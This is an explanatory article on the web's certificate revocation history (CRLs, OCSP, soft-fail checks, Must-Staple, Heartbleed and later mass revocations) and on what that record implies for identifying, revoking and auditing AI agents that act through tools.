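# What the web's certificate revocation failures teach about overseeing AI agents at scale

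## Certificates, agents and what oversight requires

A digital certificate is a file that ties a cryptographic key to a name. On the web the name is usually a domain, such as bank.example, and browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the site the user asked for. The certificates, the organizations that issue them, the browsers and the rules they all follow make up the web public key infrastructure, or web PKI. If a certificate turns out to be bad, its issuer can revoke it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Public logs of certificates help outsiders spot ones that should never have been issued.

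Security engineers now propose similar mechanisms for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools on behalf of a person or organization. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper, recommends giving each agent its own short-lived identity, so that operators can revoke a compromised agent and use audit trails to trace every action to the agent that took it. Websites and browsers have relied on revocation and logging for years, often between parties that don't know each other, so the web's record is a useful check on these proposals.

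### One browser connection

Suppose a customer types bank.example into a browser. The bank's server holds a key pair: a private key, which the bank keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The server can use the private key to compute a digital signature on a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but forging one without the private key is infeasible.

Signing software first runs the data through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short, fixed-length string (256 bits for the common SHA-256), and then signs that string. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so signing the hash is as good as signing all the data. For a message m with hash H(m), the server computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)). The browser runs Verify(public key,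 H(m), s), which either accepts or rejects the signature. Public logs also use hashes, arranged in a Merkle tree so that one short value commits to every entry.

The browser still cannot verify whose key it has. An attacker who controls the café's wifi could answer in the bank's place, send a different public key and sign everything correctly with the matching private key. Certificates guard against this. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the shared rules for web certificates, define a certificate as a document that "uses a digital signature to bind a public key and an identity". The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organization that browsers trust to issue certificates. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to put a random value on the website.

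CAs normally use their most valuable key, the root key, to sign certificates for subordinate CAs rather than websites' certificates directly. A subordinate CA then signs the bank's certificate. When the customer connects, the bank's server sends both certificates, along with a fresh signature on data from this connection. The browser checks that the bank's certificate names bank.example and has not expired. It follows the signatures up to a root certificate already stored on the customer's machine, then uses the public key in the bank's certificate to check the fresh signature. That last check matters because anyone can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but only someone with the private key can produce the signature.

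Here the CA is the issuer, the bank is the holder, and the browser is the relying party, the usual term for whoever must decide whether to accept a credential. The customer sees none of this unless a check fails.

A certificate can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A thief who copies the bank's private key can pose as the bank until the certificate expires. A CA can mistakenly issue a certificate for bank.example to someone with no claim to the domain. When a domain changes owners, the previous owner may still have a valid certificate for it and a working key.

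The Baseline Requirements give the CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that the key was stolen or that its check of who controlled the domain can't be relied on. It has five days for many other faults, such as a certificate that broke the issuing rules or a domain that its holder has lost the legal right to use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asks holders who no longer own every domain in a certificate to give "cessation of operation" as their reason for revoking it.

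Relying parties have no comparable duty. The section of the Baseline Requirements on revocation checking contains a note that they should check, but no rule requiring it. Browsers were free to accept a certificate whose status they could not determine, a policy engineers call soft-fail.

### Who decides which CAs count

The browser's trust in the bank depends on a root certificate that a browser or operating system vendor has chosen to trust. Each vendor keeps a list of trusted roots, called a root store, and runs a root program that sets the rules for joining and staying on it. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) examined five of these lists, kept by Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla, Google (for Android) and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. Each vendor had its own standards for whom to trust and when to stop trusting them. Google's Chrome browser had relied on the operating system's list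 but had just acquired its own.

A handful of lists therefore covers most web users, and few of them ever change the settings. A CA needs to be on those lists. Chrome, for example, shows warnings and error pages when a site's certificate comes from a CA outside its list, and a bank has little reason to buy a certificate that will alarm its customers. Whoever controls a list can thus make demands of every CA that wants to sell to the public. This control gives the Baseline Requirements their force. CAs and browser makers write the requirements together in a voluntary forum, and by their own terms the requirements bind nobody until software vendors adopt and enforce them.

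Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) shows how detailed the demands on CAs have become. CAs in Chrome's root store must follow the latest Baseline Requirements. By March 2027 they must be able to issue and renew every type of web certificate they offer without manual work, apart from some identity checks. From September 2027 Google will generally keep no more than two root certificates per CA owner, and it is phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. The underlying test is whether a CA's certificates bring Chrome's users more value than risk. Google may be stricter than the Baseline Requirements, but the policy states that no single organization, including Google, can grant exceptions to them.

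In 2025 two CAs failed that test, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) described a pattern of compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve, and announced that Chrome would by default reject certificates the two companies issued after July 31, 2025. Earlier certificates kept working, which spared existing sites a sudden outage. According to the trade outlet DIGITIMES (2025), Chunghwa blamed missed policy deadlines, not flawed certificates or leaked keys, and said it would suspend issuing web certificates from August 1.

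So one browser vendor's decision was enough to make a large telecom company stop issuing certificates, at least for a while. Google acted against the issuer, so no individual certificates had to be revoked. Google's decision did not apply to Chrome on the iPhone, because Apple's policies keep Chrome from using Google's root store there, and companies could override it on their own machines.

### An agent that books a flight

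*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent built on a large language model as a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. ("Plans" is shorthand for producing output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.) The model generates the plan, and the surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back.

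Say a user wants such an agent to find a flight from Lisbon to Oslo and buy it if it costs less than 400 euros. The quickest way is to give the agent the password to the user's airline account, but the airline may then struggle to tell the agent from the user. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, describes such sharing as already common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that give anyone who has them access to a software service.

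In a more careful arrangement, the user signs in to an authorization server, the service that issues credentials, and approves a limited grant, such as permission to search for flights and buy one ticket by Friday for under 400 euros. Passing authority from a person to an agent in this way is called delegation. The server then gives the agent a token, which here is a short piece of signed data that records the grant. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, supports such grants, and the token can carry an "actor" field that identifies the agent as well as the user it acts for. The broad permissions in traditional tokens can't express limits as fine as a price cap, and NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that can.

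The agent searches for flights and compares them, and eventually its model outputs a request to buy a ticket for 365 euros. The harness sends the request and the token to a tool gateway, the software that decides whether an agent's call to a tool goes through. The gateway checks the token's signature and expiry date, confirms that the grant covers this purchase, and passes the call on. The effect is that the airline charges the card and issues a ticket. Withdrawing the token a minute later will prevent another purchase but won't undo this one.

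Credentials play a role when the server issues the token and each time the gateway checks it. If the user revokes the grant, the revocation works only if it reaches the gateway before the next call. An action log, which records the tool calls, approvals and results that an agent's work produces, covers a longer period and could run from the user's approval to the airline's confirmation. It would still miss anything the agent did without going through the gateway, such as in a browser window where the user had already logged in.

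Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who copies them can use with whatever authority they carry, whereas a copy of the bank's certificate is useless without the private key. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the agent signs its requests with a private key, so that a stolen token, like a copied certificate, is not enough by itself.

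### Four tasks

To oversee this agent, somebody has to be able to do four things:

1. Know which agent acted and for whom. If the airline has a question about the booking, it should be able to trace it to this agent and this user.
2. See what the agent did, including the searches it ran and the purchases it attempted as well as the one that succeeded.
3. Stop it, ideally before the next call and not after the next ten.
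4. Hold someone responsible if the ticket was for the wrong city or the money went to a fraudster.

Identifying an agent is hard because people have not settled what makes an agent the same agent. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper that asks industry for advice, raises the question of whether the data identifying an agent should be fixed or change with each task. The Coalition for Secure AI would tie the identity to claims a machine can verify, such as a signature on the agent's current code and model, and check them at every critical operation. An agent whose code had changed would no longer match its credential.

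The third task can't be handled only by having the user approve every step. NIST warns that people who face a stream of approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading, and their approval then no longer provides the accountability it was meant to. Software therefore has to do some of the stopping, which again raises the question of what information the gateway has.

Responsibility is a separate issue. An agent has no legal personality and cannot pay for the wrong ticket, so someone else must. Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents. A token identifying the user and a log of the purchase would be evidence in a dispute, but would not establish who pays.

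The web PKI has had to handle versions of these problems among millions of parties that mostly do not know one another. Which of the four tasks did it perform at that scale, and how?

The web has too many certificate holders and relying parties for either side to vet the other individually, so both depend on a small number of issuers. Agents that deal with outside services are heading for a similar position, since an airline cannot investigate every agent that tries to book a seat. The comparison is weaker inside a single company, which can simply switch an agent off. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those that cross organizational boundaries. The web's rules make a similar distinction, since the Baseline Requirements do not cover certificates that a company issues for its own internal use.

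Agents are also less certain than websites to have only a few issuers. Otsuka and colleagues describe vendors whose products issue and verify agent identities in incompatible formats, and who disagree about whom to trust at the root. Perhaps a few large issuers will emerge, with something like a root program above them, but the web's arrangement depended on browser vendors who already stood between the sites and nearly all of their visitors.

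The travel agent's token also differs from the bank's certificate because it authorizes actions rather than only confirming a name. The certificate lets the browser conclude that it has reached bank.example, but doesn't establish whether the bank is honest or what it will do with the customer's money. With the token, the gateway has to decide whether this agent may make this purchase for this user at this moment, and a wrong decision can let the agent spend the user's money before anyone looks at a log.

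## Online revocation checks: why browsers accepted certificates they could not check

When a thief copies bank.example's private key and the CA revokes the bank's certificate, the certificate doesn't change. The thief's copy still has a valid signature and an expiry date that may be months away, so a browser can only learn of the revocation from another source. For most of the web's history, that meant contacting the CA while connecting to the site.

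### CRLs and OCSP

The older method is the certificate revocation list, or CRL. Each CA publishes a list of the unexpired certificates it has revoked, and puts the list's web address in the certificates it issues. Each entry gives the certificate's serial number, the time of revocation and sometimes a reason. The CA signs the whole list, so nobody else can delete an entry without invalidating the signature. When the bank's server presents its certificate, the browser downloads the list, verifies the signature and looks for the bank's serial number. The browser can reuse its copy until the list expires. The CA has to publish a new list by then, even if it has revoked nothing new.

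This is wasteful, because the browser needs to know about one certificate and has to download the CA's whole list, which could run to many megabytes. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard since 1999, lets it ask about that certificate alone. Chung, Lok and colleagues, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), describe the exchange:

1. The browser reads the address of the CA's OCSP server, called a responder, from the certificate.
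2. It sends the responder the certificate's serial number, along with hashes of the issuing CA's name and public key.
3. The responder returns a status, which is "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the dates between which the answer is valid. The answer carries a signature from the CA's key or from another key that the CA has authorized.
4. The browser verifies the signature and the dates. If the status is "revoked", it should reject the certificate.

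The browser should do this for every certificate in the chain except the root, so one connection can require several queries.

OCSP answers can be days old, because CAs usually prepare them in advance and store copies on servers around the world. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, surveyed several popular CAs and found that their answers were valid for about seven days. The Baseline Requirements allowed anything from eight hours to ten days. So if the CA signed a "good" answer for the bank on Monday morning and revoked the certificate at noon, the thief could keep presenting that answer until the following Monday. OCSP has a mode that prevents this replay, but few CAs or browsers used it.

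### When no answer comes

When a revocation check gets no answer, a browser can accept the certificate (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail). The certificate standard gives such a certificate the status "undetermined" but doesn't specify what the browser should do with it (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015, *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*).

In his 2012 blog post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet), Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explained why browsers chose soft-fail. One example is the captive portal, the login page that a hotel or airport shows before letting anyone onto its wifi. The page often has a certificate, but the network blocks all other traffic, including the query to the CA, until the guest has logged in. Under hard-fail the guest could never open the login page. The checks also delayed page loading.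 A successful check typically took about 300 milliseconds, and the average was close to a second.

Outages were another problem. If browsers had required an answer, they would have blocked every site that used a particular CA whenever that CA's responder went down. From April to September 2018, Chung and colleagues sent hourly queries to 536 responders from six cities or regions around the world. On average, 1.7% of the requests failed, and 36.8% of the responders had at least one outage, usually lasting a few hours. During one two-hour failure at the CA Comodo, clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul could not check about 163,000 of the million most popular sites. Hard-fail browsers in those places would have refused those sites unless they had a recent answer stored.

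Langley also expected hard-fail to attract attacks, because anyone who could flood a responder with traffic could take thousands of websites offline at once. He doubted that CAs could afford the defenses.

Ristić's history of OCSP makes soft-fail look less like a considered choice. Internet Explorer did not turn OCSP on by default until 2006, and Firefox followed in 2008. CAs had spent little on their responders, which until then had received almost no traffic. When the queries came, the responders were slow and unreliable, and browsers began to ignore their failures.

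### Where the attacker sits

For *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Langley wrote a small proxy, a program that relays a browser's traffic. It let connections to secure websites through and answered everything else, including revocation checks, with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari opened the sites with no indication of a problem. Firefox's only response was to remove the special marking it gave to extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA checks the applicant's identity more fully. Chrome on Windows showed a small warning that Langley thought most people would ignore.

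An attacker could cause the same failure on purpose. Whether that makes soft-fail worthless depends on which traffic the attacker can reach. Langley worked through the cases in posts from 2011 to 2014. He began by observing that a stolen website certificate is useful only to someone who can intercept traffic between the user and the site.

| Attacker's position | Can the attacker block the check? | Does a soft-fail check help? |
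|---|---|---|
| Near the user, for example running a fake wifi hotspot | Yes | No |
| On the backbone, for example a state that controls the cables into a country | Yes | No |
| Near the website's server | Usually not | Yes, in Langley's 2011 post; no, in his 2014 post |
| In control of the site's DNS records, which translate its name into a network address | Usually not | No, because the attacker can present an old "good" answer or get a new certificate |

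Langley wrote in 2012 that soft-fail checks were "like a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker near the user or on the backbone can see the OCSP query and drop it. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

He took longer to reject revocation checking as a defence against attackers near the server. In 2011 he thought it worked against them, since the user's query would still reach the CA and come back "revoked". ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) raised two objections, which also applied to DNS hijacks. First, the attacker could save a "good" answer from before the revocation and send it along with the certificate. That answer would stay valid for days, and owners generally notice and fix a DNS hijack sooner than that. Second, someone who controls a site's traffic can pass a CA's test of domain control and obtain a new certificate.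 The owner could get that one revoked too, but the attacker could then go to another CA.

These objections are weaker than the argument about attackers near the user. A thief who had not saved an old answer would still face the check, and having to get new certificates from one CA after another is at least a nuisance. Langley argued that this nuisance was too small to justify slowing every connection.

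He allowed one exception. A criminal can email someone a malicious program signed with a stolen key without intercepting any of the victim's traffic. The criminal then usually can't block the victim's computer from checking whether the signing certificate has been revoked, so even a soft-fail check makes the attack much harder. Stolen agent tokens look more like this case than like the web. A thief who copies the travel agent's token can present it to the airline's gateway from anywhere, without being able to interfere with the gateway's connection to the token's issuer. A soft-fail check at the gateway would therefore stop some thieves that it could not stop in a browser, though not one who managed to knock the issuer offline.

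Chrome switched off online checks for most certificates in 2012. Google instead began sending Chrome a short list of selected revocations, called a CRLSet.

### The case for checking anyway

Steve Gibson, who runs Gibson Research Corporation, thought Google had given up too easily. In April 2014 engineers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL software that could expose a server's private key, and site owners began revoking certificates in large numbers. Gibson set up a public test site whose certificate was already revoked. Firefox blocked the site, but Chrome displayed it normally until Google added a special entry to Chrome's list of revoked certificates.

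In GRC's *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Chrome's CRLSets* (2014), Gibson accused Langley of rejecting a useful safeguard because it was imperfect. Some attackers can block a check, but many cannot, and a browser that doesn't check will always miss the revocation. Gibson added that even an attacker near the user, such as in a café, would fail if the browser had downloaded the CA's CRL earlier at home, because it would already have a record of the revocation.

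Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers seldom had such a list. They preferred OCSP because it avoided the download. The certificate software built into Windows fetched a CRL only after it had stored 50 or more OCSP answers for the same CA certificate. CAs knew this and split their lists to save bandwidth, so the piece a user had might not cover the site under attack. Langley seems right to conclude that, if the protection came from having a list in advance, this was an argument for delivering lists to browsers, as Chrome did, rather than querying the CA during each connection.

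Gibson made a better argument when he pointed to Firefox's optional hard-fail setting, which closes the gap Langley complained about. He wrote that GRC had used it since Firefox first offered it and had never run into a problem. That is one small group's experience, and it doesn't show what would happen if everyone used hard-fail. Attackers had little reason to flood a responder when hardly any browser would turn a user away as a result. Liu and colleagues also favored hard-fail, and they addressed the objection about floods. They argued that OCSP answers are small signed files that can be copied, so CAs could use the same distributed networks that keep popular websites online. They also expected customers to pressure an unreliable CA once its failures had visible effects.

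### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues tested how browsers behaved in practice. They began with 74 scans, made between October 2013 and March 2015, of the whole IPv4 address space (nearly every public internet address then in common use). The scans found about 5.1 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. From October 2014, the researchers downloaded the relevant CRLs every day to see which of those certificates the CAs had revoked.

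By the end, CAs had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, up from a little over 1% before Heartbleed, which caused most of the revocations. Most of the revoked certificates were no longer in use, although the paper's summary describes the 8% as a share of certificates "served". Fewer than 1% of the certificates that servers were still presenting in the latest scans were revoked, so an ordinary user would rarely have encountered one.

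For the browser tests, the researchers created their own root certificate and installed it on each test machine so that they could issue and revoke certificates themselves. They built 244 test cases, some with a revoked certificate for the site and others with a revoked certificate higher in the chain. Some offered only a CRL, others only OCSP, and in some the CA's server was missing or unresponsive. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

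By default, no browser both checked every certificate and rejected those it could not check. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, because it rejected a site if it could not get the status of the site's own certificate. Firefox ignored CRLs and, for ordinary certificates, used OCSP to check only the site's certificate, not those of the CAs above it. Chrome on the Mac checked only EV certificates, apart from consulting its built-in list of revoked certificates.

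None of the mobile browsers in the test checked whether certificates had been revoked. The test included Safari on the iPhone and Chrome on Android, but not Firefox for Android, because the researchers could not install their root certificate on it. The Android browsers asked websites to send a signed revocation status with the certificate, but opened the page even when that status was "revoked". Liu and colleagues attributed the lack of checking on mobile to a deliberate effort to save users' bandwidth.

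These results come from software now more than ten years old, but they show how little revoking a certificate did at the time. The researchers also say that site administrators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because administrators rarely revoked.

### Stapling and Must-Staple

The signed status that those Android browsers ignored comes from a technique called OCSP stapling. The bank's server periodically requests its certificate's status from the CA, stores the signed response and sends it to each visitor with the certificate. The bank can't forge the response because only the CA can sign it. The visitor's browser doesn't have to contact the CA, so stapling avoids the extra delay and works behind a captive portal.

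Stapling alone does not stop the thief, whose server can leave out the stapled answer. The browser then asks the CA directly, the thief blocks that query, and the browser accepts the certificate under its soft-fail policy.

Must-Staple, which became a standard in October 2015, was supposed to fix this. It is a marker inside the certificate that requires browsers to refuse the certificate unless a valid OCSP answer comes with it. The thief can't remove the marker without invalidating the CA's signature. After the CA revokes the certificate, the thief can present the last "good" answer until it expires, typically within a week. Any browser that obeys the marker will then refuse the certificate. Must-Staple would have dealt with stolen keys without requiring every browser to reach every CA, though it would not have stopped an attacker who could obtain a new certificate.

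Gibson and Langley more or less agreed about OCSP Must-Staple. GRC's *The case for "OCSP Must-Staple"* (2014) calls it the solution to the revocation problem, and Gibson predicted that it would be in general use within a few years. Langley named it and certificates that last only days as likely ways to make revocation work at scale.

Few certificates carried the Must-Staple marker, and most of the browsers tested did not enforce it. In April 2018 Chung and colleagues found the marker in 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or roughly 0.03%. They then obtained a Must-Staple certificate for a test site and turned stapling off. Firefox refused the site on desktop computers and Android. Chrome, Safari, Opera, Internet Explorer, Edge and Firefox on the iPhone all accepted it without sending their own revocation query.

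The two web servers tested, Apache and Nginx, were not ready either. Neither fetched an answer from the CA before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait while it fetched one. Nginx sent the certificate without an answer, so Firefox showed an error page if the site used Must-Staple. Apache also kept sending expired answers, and if the CA's responder failed, Apache discarded an older answer that was still valid.

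A site owner who asked for Must-Staple risked losing Firefox users if the server software failed or the CA had an outage, and got no added protection for Chrome or Safari users. Scott Helme, who writes about web security, says owners did not want their sites' availability to depend on a responder they did not control. A Chrome engineer wrote in *Feature request*, a public discussion thread, that Google's own measurements showed Must-Staple was "not quite ready for prime time". Chung and colleagues had been hopeful because only a few large CAs, browser makers and server projects needed to improve their software. But all of them would have had to do this work before any of it was useful, and most never did.

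### What each query gave away

OCSP also had a privacy problem that better servers could not solve. To check a certificate, the browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA that issued it. The CA knows which site that certificate belongs to, and it also sees the user's IP address. A large CA could therefore record who visited which of its customers' sites and when. The record would have gaps, because browsers can reuse a stored answer for a few days, but it would still be revealing.

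Browsers normally sent these queries without encryption, as Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) notes, so anyone on the path, such as a wifi hotspot operator or an internet provider, could also read them. Ristić points out that a powerful eavesdropper could learn a great deal by watching the traffic to a couple of large CAs. Secure connections usually reveal the site's name to someone on the path anyway, but a government would find those names harder to collect than OCSP traffic, which goes to a few known places.

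A CRL avoids the problem because the browser downloads the whole list and searches it locally. The CA learns that someone downloaded the list, but not which certificate they were checking.

Any system in which the relying party asks the issuer about each credential has the same weakness. If the airline's gateway checked with the authorization server every time the travel agent presented its token, the server's operator would learn which services the agent used and how often. A company may welcome this when it is overseeing its own agents, but less so when the issuer is an outside firm that serves many customers.

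### The end of OCSP

In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make OCSP optional for CAs and CRLs mandatory. Microsoft's root program, the last to require OCSP, dropped the requirement in October 2024. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than any other CA, stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates in May 2025, waited for the old ones to expire, and turned off its OCSP responders on August 6, 2025.

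Aas, in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025), gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt ended the service. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of the queries, but it might have done so by accident, and a court or government could have compelled it to. The other reason was the effort of running the service. At its peak, Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second, with donated help from the network company Akamai. When it first announced the plan, in *Intent to End OCSP Service* (2024), it reassured users that most software would keep working because it accepted a certificate when it could get no answer, which was also why the checks had been so weak.

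Other CAs have been slower. Google Trust Services announced in *OCSP Support Changes* (2025) that it would drop OCSP for most of its certificates in the second half of 2025, partly because signing responses uses capacity it would need to replace certificates after a mass revocation. Some customers asked for more time, and it moved the date to May 1, 2026. Its status page still listed OCSP among its services on December 5, 2026 (Google Trust Services, 2026). HARICA, a Greek CA that serves many universities, stopped including OCSP addresses by default in March 2026 and expects to close the service by May 2027, according to a notice from RedIRIS (2026), Spain's academic network.

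Other large CAs were still answering queries this year. GlobalSign's *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) records service faults in the spring, and Sectigo (2026) reported in June that a software fault had delayed signing some answers.

Few browsers now depend on those answers. Chrome and Microsoft Edge make no online checks by default, according to the security vendor Ascertia, although a company can turn on soft-fail checks in Edge for its staff. Mozilla disabled OCSP in Firefox 142 for domain-validated certificates, the common kind for which the CA verifies only that the applicant controls the domain. Much of the remaining use of online checks is in other software, such as VPNs, and in corporate network equipment.

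Ristić thinks OCSP might still work well in one setting, a private network where the same party controls both ends of the connection. That party can keep its own responder running and can realistically refuse any credential the responder does not confirm.

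## Heartbleed and later mass revocations

A browser can't learn that a certificate is revoked until someone revokes it. In April 2014, a large share of the web's site owners had reason to revoke their certificates at the same time because Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, could expose a server's private key.

The bug was in OpenSSL's heartbeat feature, which lets a browser test whether a connection still works. The browser sends a short message and states its length, and the server sends the message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was 65,535 bytes long, and receive that byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory. The attacker could not choose which memory came back, but could repeat the request until the server returned the private key. OpenSSL kept no record of heartbeats, so server owners could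 not tell whether they had been attacked. The flaw was two years old when the OpenSSL project released a fix on April 7, 2014.

Installing the fix stopped further leaks but did not stop an attacker from using a key they already had. The owner also had to get a new certificate with a new key and have the CA revoke the old certificate.

### What site owners did

It is usually hard to know which certificates their owners should revoke, but Heartbleed made it possible. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) treated it as a natural experiment in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. They used 28 scans of the public internet, made about a week apart from October 2013 to April 2014, and kept the valid certificates for sites among the million most popular, which left 628,692 certificates from 166,124 domains. On May 6 they downloaded the CAs' revocation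 lists to see which of these the CAs had revoked.

They also had to identify servers that had once had the bug, including those already fixed. They connected to each server and noted which optional features it supported, since the combination showed whether it ran a version of OpenSSL with heartbeats. In a test, this method identified 98.1% of 8,651 servers that another team had found vulnerable on April 9.

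Owners replace certificates for ordinary reasons too, such as an approaching expiry date. The researchers attributed a replacement to Heartbleed only if it met three conditions:

- It took place on or after April 7.
- The old certificate had more than 60 days left to run.
- They had seen no more than two earlier replacements for the same name since October. This excluded owners like Google, which replaced its main certificate about every two weeks.

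The number of replacements that failed this test stayed fairly steady after April 7, which suggests that it separated the two kinds well.

By the end of April, owners had fixed the servers behind about 90% of the affected certificates. But of the 107,712 certificates that had been on vulnerable servers, owners had replaced only 26.7%, and CAs had revoked fewer than 13%. Only 40% of the replacements made because of Heartbleed came with a revocation of the old certificate, and some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020. In 4.1% of these replacements, the new certificate used the old key, so anyone who had stolen the key could use the new certificate too.

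Revocations also dropped on each of the three weekends after the first week's rush began. The CAs' publishing schedules don't explain this, because CAs had signed 95% of the revocation lists within the 24 hours before the researchers downloaded them. A CA could therefore publish most revocations within a day of deciding on them. The delay came from people, either site owners who had not asked for revocation or CA staff who had not yet entered the request, but the data don't show which.

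Zhang and colleagues asked a few system administrators what they had done and got seven replies. Most had installed the fix quickly. Several had neither replaced nor revoked their certificates, in some cases because they thought installing the fix quickly was enough, although attackers could have used the bug for two years before the fix came out. Seven replies are too few to generalize from, but they are consistent with the numbers.

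Some owners may have had better reasons. *Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, a summary by Dumitraș, who co-wrote the study, points out that soft-fail let attackers get around revocation in many browsers. Nobody knew how many keys attackers had stolen, either. Another team searched stored network traffic for Heartbleed attacks from before the announcement and found none. But attacks began 21.5 hours after the announcement, so an owner who took two days to install the fix had no reason to assume the key was safe.

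### The cost of publishing revocations

Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, managed its customers' certificates and could replace them without waiting for each customer to act. It replaced them all within ten days of the announcement and had the old ones revoked. According to Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014), this added almost 134,000 entries to a single revocation list at GlobalSign, the CA that had issued them.

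Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that GlobalSign's list of revoked certificates grew from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes after Heartbleed. Browsers downloading the list added about 40 gigabits per second of traffic. At an assumed price of $10 a month for each megabit per second, that would have added $400,000 to GlobalSign's monthly bandwidth bill. At Amazon's published prices, it would have added more than $950,000. GlobalSign paid neither amount because Cloudflare helped run its revocation servers and absorbed the extra load for free.

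Each entry was only about 35 bytes, but each browser had to download the whole list. Cloudflare gave the burden of these downloads as a reason it had not revoked everything as soon as it learned of the bug, and warned that a CA could overload its own servers by revoking too many certificates at once. Dumitraș says that some lists grew about a hundredfold and stopped responding. Soft-fail browsers would then accept the revoked certificates on those lists, so revoking too many at once could make the revocation partly ineffective.

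### Let's Encrypt in 2020

After Heartbleed, most certificate owners could decide whether to revoke, since nobody could show whose keys had leaked. But when a CA finds that it issued certificates improperly, it must revoke them by a deadline set in the Baseline Requirements, whether or not its customers are ready.

Let's Encrypt faced such a deadline in 2020. A domain owner can publish a CAA record, which lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain, and CAs must check it shortly before issuing. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) explains that when a customer asked for a certificate covering ten domains that needed a fresh check, the software picked one and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing two minutes after confirming the bug and had a fix in place about two hours later. But the bug had probably been there since July 2019, and it affected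 just over 3 million unexpired certificates. About a million of these were duplicates covering the same domains as others, according to an FAQ from Let's Encrypt (2020). The deadline was March 5, five days after the discovery.

Let's Encrypt thought that few if any of the certificates had gone to the wrong people. Its head, Josh Aas (posting as jaas), asked for an exemption in *Let's Encrypt*, a thread on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Mozilla replied that it did not grant exceptions and that the CA had to decide whether revoking on time would do more harm than revoking late.

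By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 of the affected certificates, or 56%. It chose those it believed customers had replaced or were not using, plus 445 for domains whose CAA records forbade it to issue certificates. Internet scans showed that sites were still using most of the other 1.34 million. Nearly all the certificates revoked on time were therefore ones that no site still needed.

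Let's Encrypt did not revoke the remaining certificates because it expected users to respond to the error messages by turning off revocation checks. The top Google result for Firefox's revocation error told people how to do that, and few would turn the checks back on. Users who got past many such warnings might also learn to ignore more serious ones.

Let's Encrypt was probably right about the immediate risk. But it acknowledged that the same reasoning would apply whenever a CA had to revoke millions of certificates at once, which would include a case where attackers actually held the keys. It proposed a way for CAs to tell customers' servers automatically that they needed new certificates. In the meantime, it scanned twice a week for certificates that customers had replaced, and revoked them. Its certificates lasted at most 90 days, so all the affected ones had expired or been revoked by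 May 29.

### DigiCert in 2024

DigiCert, another large CA, had only 24 hours to revoke its affected certificates. Customers could prove control of a domain by adding a DNS record containing a random value that DigiCert supplied. In one version of this test, the value had to begin with an underscore so that it could never match the name of a real subdomain. After DigiCert began rebuilding its systems in 2019, some customers passed the test without the underscore (DigiCert, 2024). The random values were so long that an accidental match was practically impossible, but the 24-hour rule for unreliable domain checks still applied.

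The error affected 83,267 web certificates. An official alert published by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, gives the number of customers as 6,807.

According to the company's report on Mozilla's bug tracker (Rowley, 2024), DigiCert disclosed the problem early on July 29 and took about 20 hours to identify the certificates and notify their owners. It counted the 24 hours from that notice, although it said the rules were ambiguous about when the clock should start. Some customers thought the email was phishing, and others said they never received it. Most replaced their certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems could not finish in a day.

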